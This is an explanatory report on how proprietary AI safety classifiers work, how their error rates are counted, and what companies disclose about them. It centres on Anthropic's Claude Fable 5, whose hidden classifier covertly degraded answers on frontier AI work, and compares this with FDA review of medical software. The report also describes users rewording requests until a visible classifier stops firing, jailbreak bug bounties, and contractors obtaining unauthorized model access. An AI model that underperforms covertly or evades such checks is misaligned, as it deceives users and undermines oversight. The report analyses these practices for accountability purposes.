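# Disclosure and secrecy for proprietary safety classifiers in deployed AI

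## What is a safety classifier, and which facts about it can be kept secret?

A safety classifier is a model that scores a request, an answer or a whole conversation for one kind of harm, such as help with building a weapon, and triggers an action when the score is high. Companies that sell AI chatbots and coding assistants run these classifiers alongside the language model that writes the answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish some details about their classifiers and keep the rest confidential. They argue that the confidential details are commercially valuable and that some people would use them to get around the safeguards. But users whose harmless requests are blocked, and everyone else who depends on the blocks working, have an interest in disclosure.

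### Where a classifier sits and what it triggers

A classifier can sit at several points between a user's request and the finished answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, describes several checks. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policy and can refuse it. A second model, the monitor, checks the text and pictures that go into the image generator, then the finished image before the user sees it. Afterwards, automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts they find.

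According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check files, search results and stored memory as well as what the user types, so text that the user never wrote can trigger a block.

Some harm is recognizable only when the request and answer are read together, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with one that scores the answer, as it is generated, in the context of the request. The change roughly halved the rate at which human testers found serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "activation classifiers", which monitor the numerical activity inside the main model, rather than the text, while it generates an answer. If this activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the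 user's screen, runs a separate check, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

A classifier acts when its score exceeds a threshold. The user may hardly notice the mildest action. In Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a flag can add instructions to the main model's prompt that steer the answer away from harm. A flag can also lead to a refusal or to a fallback, which hands the request to a different and usually weaker model, as happens with many biology questions put to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Repeated flags on one account can lead to human review, a warning or a ban. Some flags lead to reports to the authorities. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, and 2,018 of them came from a classifier that detects previously unknown images. Most of the others came from matching uploads against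 fingerprints of known images, which involves no classifier.

The main model also refuses requests without any classifier, because its developer trained it to. Outsiders can easily confuse these refusals with a classifier's, but companies build and test the two safeguards separately. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) puts the protections trained into Claude under "safety by design" and the classifiers under "safety by operation", and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also lists trained refusals and system-level classifiers as separate layers. A company can retrain a classifier or move its threshold without changing the main model. The main model's refusal is ordinary text, with no score or threshold behind it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier refuses a request, software developers who use Claude receive a stop signal and usually a category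 such as "cyber" or "bio", and that the signal can arrive before the first word or halfway through an answer.

The distinction matters when judging how good a classifier is. OpenAI tested its larger image model with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. The result was a safe image in 77.0% of cases, the safeguards blocked the attempt in 21.9%, and a forbidden image got through in 1.09%. The safeguards therefore stopped about 95% of the attempts that did not end in a safe image. Someone who saw only the 1.09% figure could not tell how much of that result was due to the main model.

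### Counting the errors

Evaluators identify a classifier's errors by comparing its outputs with a reference standard, which is an independent judgement of what is harmful, usually made by human experts. A false positive is harmless content that the classifier flags, and a false negative is harmful content that it misses.

Take 1,000,000 conversations, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are truly harmful. That share is the base rate. Suppose the classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 and misses 50. Its sensitivity, the share of truly harmful cases that it flags, is 95%. (Machine-learning papers call this recall.) Suppose it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, which makes 9,990 false positives. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone, is 99%. The classifier has now raised 10,940 flags, and the share of them that are right is

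950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%.

This share is the positive predictive value, or precision. Even with a classifier that sounds excellent, a company that banned a user after every flag would be wrong more than ten times out of eleven.

The cause is the base rate. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)),

and when harm is rare the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Run the same classifier on a test set in which half the conversations are harmful, and the positive predictive value comes out at 99%. A precision figure from such a test says almost nothing about live traffic. *ConformalGuard* (2026) makes the same point with an email filter whose false positive rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, the number rises to 750, and a test with equal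 numbers of good and bad messages would not reveal the difference.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row below shows the classifier from the example. The other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same classifier with a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations missed | False positives | Positive predictive value |
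|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| As in the example | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Higher | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44.5% |

The best row depends on what a flag triggers, because that determines how much harm a false positive does. Cunningham and colleagues use this fact in a two-stage design. In one version, a first classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a stronger one. Refusing 10% of traffic would be intolerable, but a flag from the first classifier only triggers a second check, which the user does not notice. The researchers set the second classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

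The final system described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's live traffic in a trial, a figure the publication presents as the refusal rate on harmless queries. A flag rate includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it puts a ceiling on the false positive rate. It gives no information about sensitivity, since a classifier that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero and catch no harmful queries.

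A company can also change a classifier's errors by changing the definition of harm. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate blocked from allowed content, and retrained the classifier on new data. The same announcement defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the rules' scope. Anthropic deliberately keeps dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve medicine or weapons, inside that scope, so a fallback triggered by a drug researcher's legitimate question may not count as an error. A published false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without the written definition.

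### What a company can disclose separately

A company can release some information about a classifier and withhold the rest. It has at least eight kinds of information to decide on, and current practice differs a good deal from one kind to another.

1. That the classifier exists. This is usually public. Anthropic names four areas in which classifiers can divert a Fable 5 request: offensive cybersecurity, dual-use biology, attempts to copy the model through its outputs, and some work on building advanced language models.
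2. That it acted in this case. Users usually learn this when the action is a refusal or a fallback. Claude's apps, for example, show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Steering is less visible, and Anthropic's description of it mentions no notice to the user.
3. The written definition of what it looks for. Companies tend to publish a summary and keep the full text. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), an information sheet for a free classifier that other firms can build into their products, defines each of 13 categories in a few lines. For the GPT-5.6 monitors, OpenAI showed the exact policy wording to the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, but not to the public. The gap between summary and full text is a real one: *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that a category such as "cyber abuse" contains both harmful and legitimate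 requests, so the rules have to spell out what to allow as well as what to block.
4. Error rates. These are public in part. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5.6 monitors have a sensitivity of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, on a deliberately difficult test set. It gives no false positive rate beside them, so an outsider cannot work out how many flags are right. For the image model's biology monitor it says only that recall and precision are "comparable" to those of its text systems. Anthropic charges customers for some refused requests in biology on the ground that false positives there are low, and does not say how low.
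5. Test data. Mostly secret. OpenAI built the GPT-5.6 test set from user traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples, and published none of it with the results. Anthropic's use of WildChat is an exception, though WildChat served to set a threshold and not to measure sensitivity.
6. The threshold. Almost always secret. OpenAI's free classifier returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for every category, but the information sheet does not give the cut-off between them. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant asked the company to include it with each result.
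7. Training data. Companies describe it in general terms. The same information sheet mentions public data, licensed data, expert labelling and synthetic examples. The one amount it gives is the 69,000 synthetic examples that OpenAI added for an earlier version of the model.
8. The weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model itself. For the classifiers inside the large commercial products these are secret. Some other classifiers have public weights, among them HaloGuard and the model in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which applies whatever written policy its user supplies. OpenAI calls the second-stage monitor in GPT-5.6 "similar" to that model, but has released neither the monitor nor its policy.

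Companies do publish enforcement counts, but these are a poor substitute for the fourth item. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so roughly one appeal in nine succeeded. This rate can't be applied to all bans, because the great majority of banned users never appealed and those who did may have had better cases than the rest. Some bans also don't begin with a classifier, such as those for using Claude from unsupported regions.

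### The arguments for secrecy and for accountability

When Anthropic published a report on its weapons safeguards in May 2025, it removed some passages because they were proprietary and others because they might help attackers. The first reason is trade secrecy. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret, and the law protects it as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Good training data and well-tuned classifiers are expensive to make, and a rival that obtained them could avoid that expense.

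The second reason is gaming, which means changing one's behaviour to get an undeserved result from a classifier. The argument is that someone who knows the exact rules or the threshold can reword a harmful request until it scores low enough to pass.

The case for accountability is that a classifier's errors harm people other than its developer. A false positive can deny someone an answer or lose them their account, and a false negative can hurt people who have never used the product. Outsiders also have few ways to notice when a safeguard fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. The public learned of this in August from the company's own report.

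Medical software is a useful comparison because regulators have long approved diagnostic algorithms that the public never sees. They judge these algorithms by sensitivity and specificity, which also apply to safety classifiers. The record of medical software therefore helps show how far confidential review can replace publication.

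## What happened when companies hid classifiers from their users?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new safeguards in four areas. It described three of them in the launch announcement, and users saw a notice whenever one of those three acted. The fourth made some answers worse without any notice, and Anthropic mentioned it only in the system card, a 319-page safety document. By the end of the next day, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the fourth safeguard visible too.

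### A paragraph on page 13

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because it would be so useful to attackers. The two differ in their classifiers. At launch, Anthropic told users that requests to Fable would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 if a classifier linked them to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

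The fourth safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", the building of the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic has since replaced the passage describing this safeguard in the card, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) copied it onto a blog the day after the launch. Fable would continue to answer these requests instead of switching to another model, but Anthropic would lower the quality of the answers. It could do this by altering the prompt, by using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or by parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of weights. The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

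This safeguard is separate from the one against distillation, though both target rival developers. In the original passage, Anthropic said users would see the intervention in some areas, including distillation, but not in model development. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still lists the two as separate triggers. It attributes the model-development safeguard to a worry about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections.

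The hidden safeguard was discovered by someone reading the system card, not by anyone using the product. On launch day, a Hacker News user posted a link to the card in a thread titled *System Card*, and 52 minutes later another user had quoted the paragraph describing the safeguard there. Criticism spread within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Sharon Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from open-source researchers, a former White House adviser and Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist. Neyshabur complained that a researcher using AI against Alzheimer's disease would find Fable "becoming a bit dumb" on the AI part of the work.

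Anthropic gave way late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using Claude's API would receive a reason for the refusal. The company revised the card on 11 June and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front. It kept an account of the first version only in a section on the model's welfare, where it discloses that early prototypes "caused repeated reasoning failures" in the model. The section covers whether the launched version raised signs of distress in Claude, but not how much worse the answers became.

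### Was there a good reason to hide it?

Anthropic's developer account explained why the company had hidden the classifier, in a post reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). With a visible fallback, users can see on every request whether the classifier fired, so someone trying to get past it can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. A visible classifier therefore has to withstand this probing, which takes time to get right. A hidden one gives no such signal, so the company could target it narrowly, release it immediately and expect very few false positives.

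Secrecy seems to let a company use a narrower classifier than it otherwise could. The biology classifier that shipped with Fable fits this account. It blocked nearly the whole subject because Anthropic had not finished the research needed for a precise classifier. When the company made the model-development safeguard visible, its spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives for a while.

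But the benefit is hard to verify, partly because of the secrecy itself. A biologist who asks an innocent question and is switched to Opus 4.8 sees the notice and can complain, while an engineer who gets subtly worse code sees no notice and so cannot report a false positive. The claim of "very few false positives" therefore rested on Anthropic's own testing, with no user complaints to correct it.

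Each false positive also does more damage when the intervention is hidden. A user who sees a refusal or an open fallback can try another tool, but a user who doesn't know about the intervention may build on a bad answer, and a flaw in a machine learning training pipeline can take weeks to show up. And the people Anthropic most wanted to hinder were probably the best placed to notice. A well-funded AI company can compare several models on the same tasks, and the system card had given it a reason to look. Catching so rare an intervention would have taken many trials, which an individual researcher could not have afforded.

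The hidden filter also affected other users. Once people knew that Fable was sometimes deliberately made to underperform, anyone doing machine-learning work could suspect this whenever an answer was disappointing, and had no way to rule it out. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters could be frustrating but that Anthropic was within its rights to use them. Lambert objected to the hidden one, and considers a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" (as quoted in Understanding AI) misaligned by definition.

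Other critics objected to the purpose itself and would have objected even if Anthropic had been open about it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would widen its lead by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Willison wanted the company to drop the whole category of refusals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a company may legitimately refuse to help its competitors build frontier models, and that the serious mistake was doing it without telling them. The reversal addressed Lambert's and Mowshowitz's objections but not Howard's.

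The critics have the better case on concealment, mainly because Anthropic took only about a day to decide that a visible fallback would be enough. It had already built that mechanism for biology and cybersecurity. The change meant some extra false positives, but users could see and report them.

### What the visible classifiers cost

That drawback can be serious, as the rest of the Fable launch showed. On 10 June a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8, though the same question got a normal answer a day later. Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The fallbacks were spread unevenly across users. A biologist would get one on almost every request, even if someone who used Fable for contracts or web design might never see one.

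Professional testers ran into the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch newsletter, describes how several tried to score a model that kept passing its questions to another model. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so it published two sets of scores. One accepted the answers that Opus 4.8 gave in Fable's place, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

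On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second, which moved it from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point difference consists of questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score came from Opus 4.8. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave nearly the same score, 75.14% and 74.92%, because few of its tasks involve blocked subjects. Readers who saw only a single overall score would not have known about the drop in science.

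Anthropic's own figures show a milder version of the effect in programming. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks at the command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and 20.9% of Fable's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Anthropic gave no Fable score for ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block the task.

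Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, saw Fable fall back to another model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index and published a single blended score. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable refused about 35% of them, and it scored the two groups separately. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the switch may not account for the whole gap.

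These testers could make such calculations only because the fallback left a record, though one that was hard to find. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the change of model in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. The original model-development safeguard would have left no record. A laboratory testing Fable on machine-learning engineering would have published the weakened result as the model's real ability, and a second laboratory repeating the test might have got a different result without either knowing why. Critics who raised benchmarking as an objection had worried about this kind of research.

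Open fallback does not by itself make results reproducible, because the company can retune a classifier at any time. Anthropic suspended Fable in June after the US government intervened, and added a new classifier when it restored the model. Anthropic warned in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Scores from before the suspension may not apply to the restored model.

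### Fewer fallbacks, and an unknown number of misses

The largest published change to these classifiers came on 7 August, when Anthropic rewrote the biology rules after consulting experts inside and outside the company. The rewrite cut fallbacks, which by then went to Opus 5, by 85%. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, lab results or coursework, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

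Anthropic published very little about the harm that the new version misses. It wrote that it had checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not describe the test or report the sensitivity of either the old version or the new one.

The 85% figure cannot fill that gap, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 biology fallbacks, 20 of them for truly harmful requests, and the new one causes only 1,500. If the new classifier still catches all 20 harmful requests, then all 8,500 requests that no longer trigger a fallback are harmless. If it catches only 10, then 8,490 of them are harmless and 10 are harmful. Fallbacks drop by 85% in both cases, even though in the second the new classifier misses half the harmful requests that the old one caught.

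Anthropic's explanation is consistent with either a narrower safety margin or a more accurate classifier. In the announcement's diagram, the old classifier blocks a wide margin of almost certainly harmless content, and the new classifier's boundary is closer to the dangerous material. The company also says the new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. Better discrimination reduces false positives without reducing safety, but a narrower margin probably does reduce safety, since attackers don't have to disguise a request as much to get it through. Determining how much each change contributed to the improvement would require error rates for both versions on the same test set.

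Anthropic published evidence of this kind for its cybersecurity classifiers, but nothing comparable with the biology update. When the cybersecurity classifiers launched, it reported that more than 1,000 hours of a public bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across the board, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. It also reported that Fable complied with none of an outside partner's single-message harmful requests, with or without 30 known jailbreak techniques.

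One likely reason is that users complain when they are blocked but don't report receiving an answer that the classifier should have stopped. Blocked biologists are numerous and vocal, and Anthropic had been promising them relief since June. An outsider who wanted to measure the misses would also have had little time, because on 1 September the company released Fable 5.1 and adjusted its safety interventions again, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

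### The classifiers that were switched off

A week after the biology update, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons classifiers. The gap affected the platforms where contractors talk with Claude and rate its answers to help train it, and had nothing to do with rules or thresholds. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but according to The Next Web, Anthropic conceded that many vendors had no screening that could stop even a would-be attacker with basic technical training.

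The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic's staff therefore had no list of suspicious conversations to review. They also could not have noticed a drop in flags, because these platforms had never produced any.

Once it knew, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed and pick out harmful biology. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but the random sample came from red-teaming, so it could not show what Sonnet 5 had missed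 in ordinary traffic.

Anthropic also argued that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the disclosure, explains Anthropic's reasoning that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz doubted this in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A group that already has most of what it needs may be stuck on a single problem that one good answer could solve. The averages don't rule out sustained use either, since 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people come to about 2,700 each.

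An outside tester probing the public version of Claude would have found the classifiers working normally. Contractors on the red-teaming projects may well have noticed that nothing blocked them, but they had no way to know that something should have blocked them. Anthropic itself missed the problem in its February 2026 risk report because it had not thought of the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. It has since raised its rating of the biological and chemical risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes other similar gaps more likely.

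In April 2026 someone outside Anthropic tipped the company off about a second failure on the same platforms. Contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. One was Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without any biology classifier blocking their requests. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody tipped the company off about the larger gap, and the public knows about it because Anthropic chose to publish. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not asked for one.

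Secrecy about a classifier's weights, threshold or training data, the details that companies guard most closely, caused none of these problems. Users did not know that the model-development safeguard had acted on their requests, and they learned of it because an outsider read Anthropic's description of it on page 13. For the biology rewrite, the missing fact is a sensitivity figure, which Anthropic could calculate from its own tests but outsiders could estimate only by attacking the product. In the contractors' case, the unknown fact was whether the classifier was running, which only someone with access to Anthropic's internal systems could have checked.

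## How do medical regulators check software whose algorithm stays secret?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reviews most diagnostic software before a company may sell it. The company describes its algorithm and test results to the agency in confidence. Clinicians get a label with instructions, and the public gets a short summary.

One example is IDx-DR, an eye test for people with diabetes. Clinic staff photograph the back of a patient's eyes, and the software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. In April 2018, it became the first AI device the FDA authorized to give a screening result without a clinician reading the images. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore.

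### The claim and the route to market

The process starts with the intended-use statement, which sets out what the product does, for whom and under what conditions. The statement for IDx-DR limits its use to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It covers detection of "more than mild" disease, and only in pictures from one named camera. The FDA, clinicians and the public all read the same statement. The nearest equivalent for a safety classifier is the written definition of harm, which the public rarely sees in full.

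The intended use largely determines the risk class. Class I covers low-risk products, such as bandages, and most products in this class need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk products, including most diagnostic AI. Class III covers products that sustain life or could do grave harm if they fail. A company takes one of three routes to market, depending on the class and whether a similar product is already on sale.

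| Route | When it applies | What the company has to show | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), named after a section of the law | A comparable device is already legally on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to that device: the same intended use, and no less safe or effective | A summary by the company, or its promise to supply the safety information on request |
| De Novo | The device is new in kind, with low or moderate risk | That specific rules for this type of device can keep it reasonably safe and effective | A decision summary by the FDA, and a regulation for the new type |
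| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, from scientific evidence about the device itself | A detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness data |

IDx-DR had no predecessor, so it took the De Novo route and entered class II. That opened the 510(k) route to its competitors. In 2020 the FDA cleared EyeArt, another program that reads retinal images, as substantially equivalent to IDx-DR. EyeArt's maker didn't need to see IDx-DR's algorithm, because it could compare the two products by their intended uses, general technology and test results.

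The public usually doesn't know about a pending application unless the company has announced it. The FDA doesn't add failed 510(k)s to its public database of cleared devices, so outsiders can't easily count the algorithms that failed.

### The evidence that the FDA reads

IDx tested its software on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. Specialist graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin set the reference standard, using more detailed images than the software received. The FDA's public decision summary gives results for the 819 patients with complete data. The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy (a sensitivity of 87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (a specificity of 89.5%).

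Anyone can calculate the positive predictive value from these counts. The software flagged 173 sick patients and 65 healthy ones, so about 73% of its flags were right. A clinic where only 10% of patients have the disease can calculate that about 48% of flags there would be right.

The FDA required IDx to publish the numbers. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it writes a regulation with "special controls" that every later device of the same type must meet. The one for retinal diagnostic software requires the maker to give a full technical description, including the algorithms, to the FDA but not to users. Clinical tests must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values. The label must report the clinical performance for each output, with confidence intervals, and describe the patients and the setting of the study.

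The reviewers include engineers, clinicians and statisticians. They can question the company, ask for more data and put the review on hold until it answers. They normally don't get the source code or run the software on their own test images, so the review is closer to a careful examination of the paperwork than to an independent test. They judge the company's account of a study that the company designed, although the FDA can inspect study sites and a false statement to the agency is a crime.

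### What the 2025 draft guidance would add

Most of the binding rules on what an application must contain predate modern machine learning. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, sets out what the agency wants from makers of AI devices. King & Spalding, a law firm, summarizes the requests in *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

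The first group concerns data. A company should explain how it collected and cleaned its data, how large the dataset is and whether any of it is synthetic. It should describe the reference standard and the qualifications of the people who labelled the cases. It also has to show that it kept the training and tuning data separate from the test data, since a model can score well on cases it has already seen. And it should compare the patients in the dataset with the patients clinicians will use the device on, including any differences between American and foreign patients.

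The description covers the model's inputs, outputs, architecture and training method, and how the company chose any thresholds. If several models work together, the FDA wants a diagram of how their outputs combine.

In the draft, the FDA also asks for the test results, study protocol and statistical analysis plan. It wants separate results for relevant demographic groups because an average can hide poor performance in one group. Suppose a test includes 500 sick patients from one group and 100 from another, and the software detects 90% of the first and 60% of the second. Its overall sensitivity is 85%, which looks acceptable, but it misses 40% of the sick patients in the smaller group. The FDA also wants evidence that the device gives consistent results on repeated use and that its users understand the output.

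A company would send all of this to the FDA and much less to anyone else. The label should tell users that the device contains AI and describe its inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations. It should also describe the model's architecture and the data behind it. The public summary should name the general class of model and describe the datasets, the statistical confidence of its predictions and the plan for updates. Neither list includes the source code or how the company set the threshold.

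To make the information easier to read, the FDA suggests a "model card", a structured report on an AI model's main characteristics. The template has sections for the device and its regulatory status, the model, performance and limitations, risk management, and development. The card in the draft guidance is an example that makers should adapt to their own product, according to McDermott's *FDA Reveals AI Development Cheat Sheet via Draft Guidances*. The draft includes a model card for the label and a sample 510(k) summary containing one, so a company that followed the sample would give the public much of the information it gives clinicians.

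This guidance is still a draft. The draft missed its 2024 publication target, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as a second priority. In April 2026 the head of the FDA's device centre, Michelle Tarver, told a conference that staff were still working through public comments (MedTech Dive, 2026). On 1 October the FDA moved the guidance up to its top priorities for the next twelve months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). By early December no final version had appeared. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI and issued a discussion paper on the subject in August (FDA, 2026).

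Even a final version of the guidance would only make recommendations, because FDA guidance states the agency's current thinking and a company may satisfy the law in another way. Reviewers can already ask for subgroup results in individual cases, but a company that prefers a brief public summary can leave out the model card without breaking any rule.

### The law that keeps the rest secret

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request records from a federal agency, including FDA files. The act's fourth exemption lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a company. Other laws forbid disclosure. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act separately bars FDA staff from revealing trade-secret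 methods they learn about at work.

The FDA defines a trade secret narrowly, as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its product and that took innovation or substantial effort to create. An algorithm, its weights and probably its threshold would qualify. Confidential commercial information is a wider category. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a 2019 case about food stamp sales figures, the Supreme Court held that business information can count as confidential if its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Companies can now make that case more easily, because lower courts had previously required evidence that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

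Someone who requests a complete 510(k) file gets a copy with passages blacked out. The FDA generally lets the company object before releasing anything that might be confidential. Suppliers can also keep secrets from their customers by submitting them to the FDA in a device master file.

The law also requires much less disclosure for a 510(k) clearance than for a premarket approval. For a device with premarket approval, the FDA must publish a detailed summary of the evidence on safety and effectiveness, including adverse effects. A 510(k) summary must identify the older device, describe the new one, state its intended use and compare their technology. If the decision relied on clinical tests, the summary must discuss them briefly, but no general rule requires it to give the sensitivity, the number of patients or results by subgroup. Instead of writing a summary, the company can certify that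 it will send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing. It has 30 days to answer each request and may remove trade secrets first.

The public knows the exact error counts for IDx-DR because of the special controls and the FDA's decision summary, but may know far less about another class II product. Trade-secret law doesn't explain the difference, because a sensitivity figure reveals nothing about how an algorithm works, and the FDA has published such figures for many devices while keeping their algorithms secret.

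The fourth exemption also covers only information that came from outside the government. An agency's own findings about a company are harder to withhold, as a recent case suggests. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI, describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. Medicare's administrators had sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors without telling the public. The records revealed a serious weakness in the system but did not expose any vendor's algorithm. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians reversed more than half of the cases the AI had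 not approved.

### Updates after approval

A company that changes its software significantly must normally apply to the FDA again. This rule suits a hip implant better than a model that its maker could retrain every month. In 2022, Congress created an alternative called the predetermined change control plan, which lets a company list future updates for the FDA to approve in advance.

The three parts of a plan describe each intended change, set out how the company will develop and test it (including the performance the new version must reach), and assess the risks. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP Streamlining FDA Approval for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The guidance explains how plans work on all three routes to market and when a change still needs a new application (Brown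 and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it on new data to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity. If the retrained version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it with an updated label and no new application. If the retrained model can also predict instability 15 minutes before it happens, the maker may not add that claim under the plan, however well the prediction works, because the FDA has not reviewed the evidence for it. Predicting instability is a different intended use from detecting it, and a clinician would respond differently to each.

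The FDA sees the whole plan, including the test methods and the pass marks. The label clinicians read should state that the device may change, and an updated label should describe what has changed. The FDA also recommends that the public summary outline the planned changes and how the company will test them. The company keeps the results of each later test in its own records. An FDA inspector can ask for them, but outsiders don't automatically get them.

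### Reports of harm

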